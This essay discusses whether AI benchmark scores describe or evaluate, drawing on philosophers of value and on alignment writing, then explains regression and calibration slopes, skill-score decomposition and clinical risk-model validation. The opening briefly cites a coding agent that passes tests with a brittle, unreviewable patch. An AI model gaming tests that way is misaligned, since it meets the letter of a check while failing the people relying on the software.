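Benchmarks often have to rank systems that all achieve the stated end. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* describes a coding agent that passes its tests with a brittle patch that nobody could review. Another agent finds the fault, leaves the program's other interfaces unchanged and recovers when a test fails. The two agents tie if the problem is to make the tests pass, but the second is better if the problem is to repair the software. The paper defines an evaluation as a procedure $E: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$,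 where $\mathcal{X}$ is the evidence that the evaluator accepts and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible judgments, and it requires the evaluator to decide which properties of the evidence count. After that, running $E$ can be entirely mechanical.

A designer could reply by putting everything relevant into the problem statement. But each addition, such as "and the patch should be easy to review", contains another word open to interpretation. *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel* (Holroyd, 2023) discusses a version of this regress raised by the philosopher Ludwig. A sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends has to define "religious" and "friend", and the definitions will contain further disputable terms. Holroyd answers that researchers should spell out the terms that people actually disagree about, and needn't worry that some judgments will always remain.

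The philosopher Charles Taylor considers someone who says "This is a good car" and then won't recommend it to a friend who is choosing one. The speaker has to take the words back or give a further reason, such as the price or the friend's dangerous driving. Taylor thought it misleading to split the word "good" into a descriptive and an evaluative "meaning", and preferred to speak of two connected aspects of how people use it. Someone who publishes a table of the "best" models is in much the same position as the speaker with the car. They could say they were only reporting which systems met a standard, but readers who came for help in choosing would be right to feel misled.

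So the claim is true of the narrow statement that one system meets a fully specified standard better than another, but not of most scores as people publish and use them.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The opposite claim, that no metric is purely descriptive, is most plausible for metrics with names such as "toxicity" or "fairness". Philosophers call the concepts behind such words *thick*, a term Bernard Williams introduced, because they both describe and evaluate. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, gives "well-being" as an example. It is good to have, but it also involves a certain amount of health and not being lonely or depressed. Anyone who knows the word "toxic" knows that fewer toxic replies are better, so a column headed "toxic replies" hardly needs an arrow to show which direction is better.

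Nagel had already responded to this argument as made by the political philosopher Leo Strauss. Strauss said that a factual report on a concentration camp that never mentioned cruelty would be a "bitter satire", because every reader would see that the acts were cruel. Nagel agreed that people who call an act cruel usually express disapproval, but he held that the disapproval can still be separated from the description, just as a physicist can separate a pump's output from disappointment with the pump.

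Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that this separation fails for thick concepts. To apply "cruel" to new cases, a person has to understand what people find wrong with cruelty. Someone who had only a list of physical movements and injuries would soon misclassify cases, because cruel acts share no neutral feature that identifies them. Putnam added that scientists rely on values such as coherence and simplicity when they choose between theories. He rejected the belief that every meaningful statement falls wholly on one side of the distinction between facts and values, though he thought the distinction useful for particular purposes.

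The argument affects the usual defence of scientific neutrality. *A Historical Perspective on Values* (Franco, 2024) explains that several philosophers, including Nagel, based that neutrality on a difference between the language of science and the language of value. Thick words don't fit neatly into either. Kovesi (1978) complains that philosophers protect the division by assuming, each time an argument for it fails, that there must be another one. That is a fair complaint about people who take the division for granted, but it doesn't answer Nagel's example, a specific case of someone doing what Putnam thinks impossible for words like "cruel".

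Suppose a company wants to count toxic messages on a forum. A program could count messages that contain any of 200 swear words without any sense of what is wrong with toxicity, but it would flag two friends joking and miss a polite message telling a newcomer that people like her don't belong. To do better, the company has to ask people who understand what makes a message hurtful, as Putnam's argument predicts. Suppose five people read each message, and the company reports the share of messages that at least three of them called toxic. Each reader made a value judgment, but the share is a fact about their answers, and someone who thought all five were oversensitive could accept it. Putnam seems right that no neutral list could replace the readers, but it doesn't follow that a count of their verdicts can't be a descriptive metric. If the company labels the share simply "toxicity", however,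 it is making a value judgment.

### Mixed claims

Scientific findings can have the same structure. Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation *mixed* if defining at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Psychologists measure well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, as satisfaction with life, or as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning, among other things. Whichever measure they use, they take a position on what is good for people. "This training method makes a lending model fairer" is also a mixed claim.

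Alexandrova thinks a follower of Nagel would rewrite such claims as conditionals, such as "if well-being means life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it". For example, suppose two lending models each assess 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group 1 (60 would repay) | Group 2 (40 would repay) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | approves the 60 who would repay | approves the 40 who would repay |
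| Model Y | approves 50, all of whom would repay | approves 50, of whom 40 would repay |

If fairness means approving the same share of each group, Y is fairer, because it approves 50% of each group while X approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. If fairness means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, X is fairer, because it approves all of them while Y approves 83% of those in group 1 and 100% of those in group 2. Both of these "if" statements are true, and people who disagree about fairness can accept both.

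Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgment to an earlier stage, because someone still has to choose which definitions to test. She finds problems with several ways of avoiding that choice. Researchers can't simply adopt the definition of the community they study, because its members disagree. Nor can they test every definition, because there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. Leaving the choice to philosophers or elected officials would, she thinks, waste what scientists know. Psychologists who have seen what happens to orphans in institutions, for example, have good reason to count attachment as part of a child's well-being. Similar choices also keep arising in the details of a study, long after the main definition is settled.

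Holroyd agrees that choosing a definition requires value judgments, so conditional wording doesn't make science value-free, but he thinks scientists should use it anyway. Suppose an economist asks people which class they belong to and finds that their answers correlate with lifetime savings. If she reports only that "class" correlates with savings, a colleague who defines class by occupation may build on a result she never obtained. Conditional wording prevents this, and it also suggests testing the other definition. She can still argue elsewhere in the paper that her definition is the best one, so her expertise isn't wasted.

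For metrics, Holroyd's position seems the most workable. A benchmark's designers can report that X is fairer on one definition and then argue for that definition. The weakness is that people tend to drop the definition when they repeat the claim, and whoever writes the press release will probably just say that X is fairer.

Alexandrova names two dangers when this happens. One is *inattention*, where researchers don't notice their own value judgments. For example, a Treasury economist once told a British civil servant that evaluation simply means cost–benefit analysis. The other is *imposition*, where the people under study have good reason to reject the values in the measure. Prominent economists have proposed measuring national well-being by the average balance of good and bad feelings, but citizens who care more about justice or mutual trust could reasonably object.

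Her rules against these dangers are to make the value presuppositions explicit, to check whether the result survives disagreement about them, and to consult the people concerned. The second rule is easy to apply to a benchmark. In the table, the two definitions of fairness rank X and Y in opposite orders, so a buyer has to choose between the definitions. If X had beaten Y on both, the buyer wouldn't need to choose.

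She also distinguishes a value judgment in the definition from wishful thinking about the result. A definition limits what researchers can find. Those who measure well-being by life satisfaction can't identify someone who is doing well but complains all the time, just as a test that checks only final answers can't reveal a careless method. But once researchers have settled the measures, the methods and the level of proof they require, they can keep their values out of the decision to accept the finding. A lender that chose equal approval rates as its standard couldn't then change the count because it disliked the result.

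### Values in the choice of what to measure

Even a count of words reflects somebody's interests, because people choose what to count. The sociologist Max Weber, whom Nagel quotes at length, argued that this is true of all study of culture, since only a small part of reality seems significant to people and their values determine which part. Yet Weber also vigorously defended value-free social science. He thought scientists have to understand the values of the people they study, but that approving or disapproving of those values is not part of their work as scientists.

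These positions are consistent because choosing a subject is different from approving of a result. Nagel adds that natural scientists choose their subjects in the same way. A physiologist who studies how the body keeps a constant temperature presumably finds this more interesting than something else, but that interest doesn't affect whether the evidence is good. Similarly, the company may count words because it worries about wasting customers' time, but Assistant A's replies average 80 words even if the reader likes long replies. Values guided the choice of measurement, but the measurement doesn't rank the assistants by merit.

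Alexandrova thinks this defence doesn't apply to her own field. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she describes scientists who say their job is to study how people's experiences vary with personality or social status, not to decide what well-being truly is. She considers this a big mistake. The scientists' position looks reasonable if they only report on experiences, but it becomes much weaker if they also draw conclusions about well-being.

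Researchers' values can also affect how much evidence they require. Nagel describes a manufacturer that tests a new batch of medicine on 100 guinea pigs, three of which become gravely ill. The batch might be toxic, or the three might have been ill for another reason. Accepting the batch risks patients' lives, and rejecting it could waste the money spent on a good one. For a given test, a rule that makes one of these errors rarer generally makes the other more common. The experimenter therefore has to decide how much each error matters, perhaps by refusing any rule that would pass a toxic batch more than once in a hundred decisions.

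The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that damages files in three out of 100 test runs. Whether to call it safe depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer would do, but the count of three out of 100 doesn't. Nagel points out that a physicist choosing between two hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms may have nothing at stake except getting it right, so statistical theory alone doesn't show that every assessment of evidence involves special values. This seems correct, although few AI safety tests are as remote from practical decisions as the physicist's choice.

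People's interests always influence what they measure, so in that sense no metric is purely descriptive, but not every metric ranks systems by merit.

### The same dispute about AI benchmarks

Recent writing on AI evaluation addresses both sides, mostly without citing these philosophers. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, is close to the view that scores are evaluative throughout. "Alignment" usually means that an AI system acts in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix argues that this definition doesn't specify whose values, or how closely the system must follow them. He calls alignment a "relational and evaluative judgment" and proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides.

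LaCroix borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI system can go wrong because its formal objective misses what the principal wants, because the principal can't see what the system is doing, or because several principals want different things. A system could do almost exactly what the company running it wants, and be almost fully transparent to that company, but still be misaligned for the people it affects. He concludes that engineers can't solve alignment by technical design alone, and that institutions have to keep negotiating the standard. His argument is convincing about the choice of standard, but it leaves room for Nagel's other kind of judgment, because once somebody has specified the principal and the objective, testers can check which of two systems comes closer to that objective.

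Carro and colleagues (2025) come closer to Nagel's division by separating the criteria for a good output from the functions that quantify them. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* also allows for description, because it counts diagnostic reports, as well as rankings and pass marks, as possible outputs of an evaluation.

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), argues that evaluation should describe what a model is and which values appear in its answers. Johnson objects to benchmarks that declare what a model ought to be, and to single figures that conceal differences between the people or qualities behind them. For example, the "win rate" that OpenAI published for an early model in 2022 combined many people's preferences into one number. But Johnson also argues that benchmarks shape what models appear to be, and that asking a model a question is never a neutral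 observation. To illustrate sensitivity to wording, the thesis uses tests on PaLM, a Google model from 2022, that compare asking how important religion is with asking how unimportant it is.

There is no contradiction here if "descriptive" means what Weber's position allows, a result that doesn't rank by merit even though values influenced how people obtained it. Johnson's World Values Benchmark shows how this can work. It puts questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to a model in several wordings, averages the results and compares them with the answers of people in different countries. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. If $P_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$ and $M_i$ is the model's share, one form of it is

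$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

Suppose a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time. Its divergence is about 0.23 from a country where 90% of people say yes, and 0.02 from a country where 50% do. The model is closer to the second country, but the divergence doesn't measure whether that is good or bad.

On a question about whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, Johnson found the model "most closely aligned with Russia and Vietnam" and furthest from the Netherlands. Johnson uses "aligned" here only to describe a statistical distance, whereas LaCroix uses it to express an evaluative judgment. A Dutch school that wanted a tutor with views typical of the country could use the distance from the Netherlands as a score, with smaller being better. The school would then have to explain why a tutor should share the majority's views.

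## What a regression slope says about predictions, and what it leaves out

Some statistics, such as the slope of the outcomes on the predictions, can be mistaken for scores because they compare a system's predictions with what actually happened. A slope can be larger than 1, and some very bad predictions have a slope of exactly 1. The slope of about 0.9 in the four-point TorchMetrics example therefore shouldn't be read as a high score out of 1.

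### What determines the slope

Write $f$ for a prediction and $x$ for the outcome, as forecasters often do (in the four-point example, $x$ was the prediction). Let $r$ be the correlation between them, and let $s_f$ and $s_x$ be their standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a set of values from their mean. By the definition of correlation, multiplying each prediction's deviation from its mean by the matching outcome's deviation gives an average product of $r s_f s_x$. The slope is that average product divided by the average squared deviation of the predictions, $s_f^2$:

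$$b = \frac{r\, s_f s_x}{s_f^2} = r\,\frac{s_x}{s_f}.$$

The slope rises when predictions follow the outcomes more closely, but it also rises when predictions vary less. A forecaster who moved every prediction halfway towards the average prediction would double the slope without knowing anything more about the weather.

The means of $f$ and $x$ don't appear in the formula. If someone adds a constant $c$ to every prediction, the mean prediction also rises by $c$, and each prediction stays exactly as far from the mean as before:

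$$(f + c) - (\bar{f} + c) = f - \bar{f}.$$

Adding a constant to every prediction changes neither $r$ nor $s_f$, so the slope doesn't change either. In the four-point example, adding 100 to every prediction would leave the slope at 0.897, although each prediction would then be about 100 too high.

The slope also doesn't show how far the outcomes scatter around the line. It equals 1 whenever $s_f/s_x$ equals $r$. Predictions with a correlation of 0.9 meet this condition if they vary 90% as much as the outcomes, and predictions with a correlation of 0.1 meet it if they vary 10% as much. The line leaves $1 - r^2$ of the outcomes' variance (the squared standard deviation) unexplained, which is 19% in the first case and 99% in the second.

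### Splitting a skill score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how the slope relates to a score that does measure how close forecasts come to the outcomes. The score starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $(f-x)^2$, and compares it with the error of a very simple alternative. Someone who always predicted the mean outcome would have an MSE of $s_x^2$, so the *skill score* is

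$$SS = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_x^2}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast only as accurate as always predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains an online guide to checking weather forecasts, notes that this score is also called the "reduction of variance".

The score depends on which reference forecast is chosen. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, give an invented climate record in which a system has an average error of 0.22 in both halves. The reference forecast's error is 0.26 in one half and 0.24 in the other, so the system's skill is 0.15 and 0.08 respectively.

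To derive Murphy's decomposition, split each error into a part that comes from the means and a part that comes from the deviations:

$$f - x = (\bar{f} - \bar{x}) + \big[(f - \bar{f}) - (x - \bar{x})\big].$$

Then square both sides and average over all the cases. The deviations average to zero, so the product of the two parts drops out, leaving

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{f} - \bar{x})^2 + s_f^2 + s_x^2 - 2r\,s_f s_x.$$

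Dividing by $s_x^2$ and subtracting from 1 gives

$$SS = 2r\,\frac{s_f}{s_x} - \left(\frac{s_f}{s_x}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{f} - \bar{x}}{s_x}\right)^2.$$

Adding and subtracting $r^2$ completes a square:

$$SS = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_x}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{f} - \bar{x}}{s_x}\right)^2.$$

The documentation of climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, gives the same formula and names its terms. The term $r^2$ is the squared correlation. The score cannot exceed $r^2$, because the other two terms can only reduce it.

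The *conditional bias*, $r - s_f/s_x$, measures whether the predictions vary too much or too little, given how well they follow the outcomes. It is zero when $s_f/s_x = r$, which is the condition for a slope of 1. In terms of the slope, its square is

$$\left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_x}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{s_f}{s_x}\right)^2 (b - 1)^2.$$

The *unconditional bias*, $\bar{f} - \bar{x}$, is the amount by which predictions are too high or too low on average. Dividing it by $s_x$ expresses it in units of the outcomes' standard deviation.

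A slope of 1 therefore shows that one penalty is zero. It gives no information about the other penalty or about the ceiling.

The working group's guide includes ten days of temperature forecasts that readers can use to check the formula. On the coldest day the forecast was 5°C and the temperature was −1°C. On one of the warmest, the forecast was 19°C and the temperature was 23°C. These days suggest that the forecasts were too cautious at both ends, and the slope of 1.19 is consistent with that. Subtracting 0.020 for conditional bias and 0.013 for the average error of 0.8°C from the squared correlation of 0.836 gives a skill score of 0.803. Calculating the score directly from the MSE of 10 and the variance of 50.76 gives the same result.

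### Four temperature forecasts

Suppose the temperature over a year has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 10°C, and four companies sell daily forecasts with the following properties.

| Forecast | $r$ | $s_f$ | Mean | Slope | Squared correlation | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
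| B | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 4.5 | 20 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | −0.19 |

Forecast C has the highest slope but isn't the best forecast. Treating a slope of 1 as the target, as with the target-value scores for reply length, doesn't solve the problem, because A, B and D then tie for first place and C comes last, although C has the second-best skill score. The typical miss, measured as the square root of the MSE, is 4.4°C for A, 6.3°C for C, 8.7°C for B and 10.9°C for D. Assuming 20°C every day would be slightly more accurate than relying on D.

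D is a bad forecast, but it is forecast A with 10 degrees added, so a customer who knows this can subtract 10 and have the best forecast on the market. C can also be turned back into A, by doubling its distance from 20°C. On days when C is 24.5°C, for example, doubling the 4.5-degree difference gives 29°C, which is the average temperature on those days. No adjustment of this kind helps with B, because shifting or stretching a set of predictions can't raise its correlation with the actual temperatures.

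Whether B is better than D therefore depends on what the customer will do with the forecast. Someone who uses it to pick a coat is better off with B. An electricity company that has last year's forecasts and temperatures on file can correct for D's error, and should prefer D. The skill score ranks B higher because it is calculated from the uncorrected forecasts. Using it to choose between B and D assumes that customers want a forecast they can take at face value, which is reasonable for the public.

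The skill score also doesn't treat slopes above and below 1 alike. If a forecast is right on average, then $s_f/s_x = r/b$, and the formula simplifies to

$$SS = r^2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)^2\right].$$

A slope of 2 loses a quarter of the available skill, as C does, while a slope of 0.5 loses all of it. Timid forecasts never do worse than the constant mean if they have a positive correlation and no average bias, but exaggerated ones can. Scoring slopes only by their distance from 1 would get this wrong, penalizing a slope of 2 twice as heavily as a slope of 0.5.

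### Correlation as potential skill

Forecasts A, C and D have the same correlation, 0.9, but very different skill scores. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, concluded that a squared correlation of this kind measures potential skill rather than actual skill. They were writing about the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and observed departures from the long-term average for the place and season. Meteorologists often use it to evaluate weather models.

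Murphy and Epstein applied a version of the decomposition to a small sample of forecasts of air-pressure patterns, made between one and ten days ahead. After about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. They describe the loss as a result of keeping features in the forecast map that the model can't predict.

The formula makes it fairly easy to see how this happens. Suppose a model's maps for next week contain as many strong highs and lows as real weather does, so $s_f = s_x$. With no average bias, the skill score is then

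$$SS = r^2 - (r - 1)^2 = 2r - 1.$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the potential skill is 0.36 but the actual skill is 0.20. With a correlation of 0.5, the actual skill is zero. In both cases the slope equals the correlation, and a slope below 1 means the model predicts storms with more confidence than its accuracy in locating them justifies.

In a later paper, *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, Murphy (1995) concluded that the correlation and its square aren't enough on their own to judge firmly how good a forecast is, or which of two forecasts is better. Forecasts A and D have the same correlation, although one is the best forecast and the other is the worst.

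But potential skill can be the right thing to compare if somebody is going to correct the forecasts anyway. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, make this case for solar power. A developer who tunes forecasts to minimize the average absolute error will usually do worse on squared error than one who tunes for squared error, so a ranking by squared error partly reflects what each developer was aiming at. Mayer and Yang propose scoring each forecast as if someone had first given it the best straight-line correction. After that correction, the root mean square error depends only on the correlation and on how much the outcomes vary:

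$$\text{RMSE} = s_x\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

Mayer and Yang tried this on 32,400 sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar output, each covering a full year. Their skill scores use the root mean square error and a reference forecast that blends the long-run average with the latest observation, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. The set with the lowest squared error scored 36.13%, and the set with the lowest absolute error scored 33.65%. The potential scores of these two sets were nearly equal, at 36.42% and 36.07%. Mayer and Yang warn that some sets with high potential scores had large errors because they were badly biased, like forecast D.

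They also point out that forecasts tuned to minimize squared error always vary less than the outcomes. This follows from the slope formula, since a slope of 1 requires $s_f = r s_x$ and $r$ is below 1 for any imperfect forecast. Forecast A has a standard deviation of 9°C, while actual temperatures have a standard deviation of 10°C, so it predicts too few very hot and very cold days. A city planning for heatwaves might stretch A's predictions until they varied as much as actual temperatures. The slope would fall to 0.9 and the skill score from 0.81 to 0.80, but the number of extreme days would be more realistic. Whether a slope of 1 is the right target therefore depends on what people want from the predictions.

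### The calibration slope in medicine

Medical researchers use this type of slope, called the *calibration slope*, to check models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. Calibration is the agreement between the predicted risks and how often the condition occurs.

Because the outcome is yes or no, researchers usually fit the line to odds rather than to probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. If $q$ is the predicted risk and $p$ is the actual one, the line is

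$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $b$ is the calibration slope. When $a$ is zero, the actual odds are the predicted odds raised to the power $b$. With a slope of 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) really have a risk of 75% (odds of 3), and patients with a predicted risk of 10% really have a risk of 25%. The predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 2, patients with a predicted risk of 75% really have a risk of 90%, so the predictions are too moderate.

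In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give the slope a target of 1 and the calibration intercept a target of 0. The intercept, which researchers usually estimate with the slope held at 1, shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. One of their examples is a model of coronary artery disease that researchers built on 5,677 patients in Europe and America and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were both too extreme and too high.

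Neither number measures *discrimination*, a model's ability to assign higher risks to people who have the event than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), or c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much like correlation, AUC doesn't detect predicted risks that are all too high or too low, because adding a constant to everyone's log-odds leaves it unchanged.

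A model can order patients well by risk and still overestimate that risk, which can affect treatment for many people. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2–2011 had 0.771, so Framingham was marginally better at ordering patients. But Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

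A model can meet the targets for both slope and intercept and still be poorly calibrated. The best straight line through its results can have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 even if the model underestimates risk for patients at both ends of the range and overestimates it for those in the middle. Van Calster and colleagues therefore class the two numbers as a test of "weak calibration" and recommend drawing the whole curve when there are enough patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, also recommends reporting the curve, along with the slope, the overall calibration and the ratio of observed to expected events.

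### A slope of 1.00 in Kenya

Smart Triage is a model that helps staff at busy hospitals decide which sick children to see first. Its developers built it using data from a hospital in Jinja, Uganda. It uses nine pieces of information, such as heart rate, temperature and whether the child has difficulty breathing, to estimate a child's risk, mainly of needing admission for more than 24 hours.

In *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 2,539 children at Mbagathi County Hospital and 2,464 at Kiambu County Referral Hospital, both in Kenya. They wrote that a slope of 1 is ideal and a slope above 1 means the range of predictions is too narrow. However, they also graded a slope of 0.5 or less as "non-informative", one between 0.5 and 0.7 as poor, and one of 0.7 or more as good.

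These are the same cut-offs that they used for AUC, where 0.5 is chance and higher is better, but they don't suit a slope. If someone doubled every distance from the mean in forecast A, the slope would be 0.5, yet the correlation would still be 0.9, so the forecast would still be informative. The top band also has no upper limit. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for sperm DNA fragmentation* reports a model with an AUC of 0.945 and a slope of 2.196 at a second clinic. The bands would class that slope as good, although the paper explains that the predicted risks were too moderate.

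At Kiambu, Smart Triage had a slope of 1.00. Nobody could ask for a better one, but the predicted risks were much too high. To correct them, Kigo and colleagues changed the constant in the model's formula from −32.888 to −34.201. The difference is 1.313 on the log-odds scale, and

$$e^{1.313} \approx 3.7,$$

so the predicted odds had been about 3.7 times too high. A child with a predicted risk of 40%, enough to count as an emergency, had a corrected risk of about 15%.

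They calculated the correction by comparing the odds of the observed outcome rate with the odds of the mean predicted risk:

$$\text{correction} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{observed rate}/(1 - \text{observed rate})}{\text{mean predicted risk}/(1 - \text{mean predicted risk})}\right).$$

At Kiambu, 112 children (4.5%) had the outcome, but the correction implies a mean predicted risk of about 15%. At Mbagathi, the slope was 0.72, also "good" on Kigo and colleagues' scale, but the correction implies that the predicted odds were about 4.5 times too high. Kigo and colleagues saw the overprediction in their graphs and attributed it to lower admission rates and less anaemia in the Kenyan hospitals, which are outside the areas where malaria spreads locally.

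How much the overprediction matters depends on how staff use the model. Subtracting 1.313 from every child's log-odds doesn't change how the children rank by risk, so a nurse who only needs to know whom to see next could use the original formula. Its AUC at Kiambu was 0.784, so it would give her reasonable guidance. The correction matters to a doctor who wants to tell a parent how likely admission is, or to a hospital that plans its beds by adding up the children's predicted risks.

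It also matters wherever staff sort patients with fixed cut-offs. After the correction, Kigo and colleagues chose new cut-offs for Kiambu, and the emergency group grew from 135 children to 210. It then included 51 of the 112 children with the outcome, up from 41, but it also moved 65 more children without the outcome to the front of the queue. These changes came from the choice of cut-off, not from an improvement in the model. The exact equivalent of the old 40% cut-off would have been about 15%, but they chose 10.8%.

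### How researchers have read the slope

The name "calibration slope" probably encourages people to read too much into the statistic. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, traced it to a 1958 paper by David Cox, which never used the word "calibration". Cox called the slope a measure of "spread". Predicted probabilities "do not vary enough" if the slope is above 1 and "vary too much" if it is below 1.

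Stevens and Poppe then searched for medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term. In their initial count, reported in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018), 30 of 40 papers explicitly interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. For the full article, they excluded seven papers about methods and examined the 33 that tested a model. Of these, 25 interpreted the slope as calibration, one as discrimination, and seven gave no interpretation. In 17 of the 33, the slope was the only measure of calibration. Some of the 17 tested a regression model only on the data used to build it, where the average prediction is bound to be right, so leaving out the intercept did less harm. But Stevens and Poppe argue that authors should show good overall calibration even then, because not all newer algorithms guarantee it.

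To show what the slope can miss, they took a published formula that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home. On one set of real patients, its slope was 1.015. They then added 30 mm Hg to every prediction, so the formula overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg. The slope was still 1.015 and, as with forecast D, didn't reveal the error.

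They also reanalysed a study of deep-vein thrombosis with 12 sets of patients. The researchers built a model on 11 sets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested on every set. Across the 12 tests, the "calibration" slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the c-statistic, which measures discrimination, and 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed cases, which measures overall calibration.

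That result is weak support for treating a higher slope as better in general, because it probably depends on the 12 models being nearly the same. Any two of them shared most of their data. If the spread of the predictions hardly changes from one test to the next, the formula $b = r s_x/s_f$ makes the slope rise and fall mostly with the correlation. This doesn't hold for comparisons between unrelated models. *Development and validation of the CARE-DM model to predict the cardiovascular risk* reports a slope of 1.13 for older people with diabetes, after a correction for testing the model on its own data. The observed number of events was almost exactly the expected number, but the c-statistic was only 0.65. The model resembles forecast B, with well-calibrated risks but a limited ability to tell patients apart. The sperm DNA model has a slope nearly twice as high and a much better AUC, and resembles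 forecast C.

Recent papers that report the intercept as well as the slope make it much easier to see whether predictions are too high or too low overall. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* tested a score for people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. It reports a slope of 0.90 but an intercept of +0.71, so the odds of the heart restarting were about twice as high as predicted. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, which studied patients recovering from aortic repair, reports a slope of 0.859 and an intercept of 1.633, so the model seriously underestimated the risk of a long stay.

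A slope near 1 doesn't show on its own that a model ranked patients correctly by risk. Forecast B also has a slope of 1, and it puts many days in the wrong order. The aortic paper treats its slope, which didn't differ significantly from 1, as a sign of correct ranking, but the evidence for that is the AUC. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the slope was close to 1, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.634 to 1.085.

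In *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, Stevens and Poppe (2021) suggest renaming the slope "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread". They also propose describing predictions by their bias, spread and ordering instead of dividing everything into calibration and discrimination. These correspond fairly closely to the unconditional bias, the conditional bias and the correlation in Murphy's formula, although ordering isn't quite the same as correlation. The proposal seems a clear improvement, because "spread" doesn't imply that one number is enough to validate a model.

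### Using the slope to find a fault

The regression slope is useful for diagnosing problems with predictions, but not for ranking models. When predicted risks are correct on average, the slope shows whether they are too extreme or too moderate, which helps researchers choose a correction.

The predictions needed different corrections at the two Kenyan hospitals. At Kiambu, where the slope was 1.00, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard test of fit, no longer showed a significant mismatch between predicted and observed risks once the constant was changed ($p = 0.31$). At Mbagathi, where the slope was 0.72, it still showed one after the change ($p < 0.01$). Van Calster and colleagues advise against this test because it groups patients arbitrarily and doesn't show what kind of mismatch there is, but here its results are consistent with the slopes. The predicted risks at Mbagathi were too spread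 out as well as too high, and changing the constant can't correct the spread.

The slope can also reveal *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits accidental patterns in the data used to build it. Because these patterns don't hold for new patients, the model's predictions for them are too extreme and the slope falls below 1. Researchers can't detect this by calculating the slope on the original data. In an ordinary least-squares regression, the slope of the outcomes on the fitted values is exactly 1, however useless the model is, because the fitting has already chosen the best scale.

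Researchers therefore have to test the model on patients whose data weren't used to build it, or imitate such a test by resampling the data. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* reports a slope of 1.005 on the data used to build its model. The slope fell to 0.896 after a correction based on resampling, and to 0.846 when the researchers predicted each child's outcome from a model built on all the other children. The paper describes the 1.005 as excellent calibration, but the two lower slopes are better estimates of the slope to expect in new patients.

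Researchers can then shrink the predictions. Bruijn, Schuit and colleagues (2018) built a model of preterm delivery from 1,783 women, multiplied every predictor's weight by 0.92, and re-estimated the constants to keep the average predicted risk right. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion makes the predicted risks less extreme and raises the slope on new patients. If the patients come from a single population and share one constant, shrinking doesn't change their order, so the predicted risks become more believable but the model gets no better at telling who will deliver early.

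## Slopes read as verdicts on governments, economies and AI training

The calibration slope has an agreed target of 1. Researchers have also used slopes to compare governments, economies and ways of training AI models. The right value for these slopes is much less clear, because it depends on the problem a government or a training method is meant to solve.

### Policies that follow opinion and policies that match it

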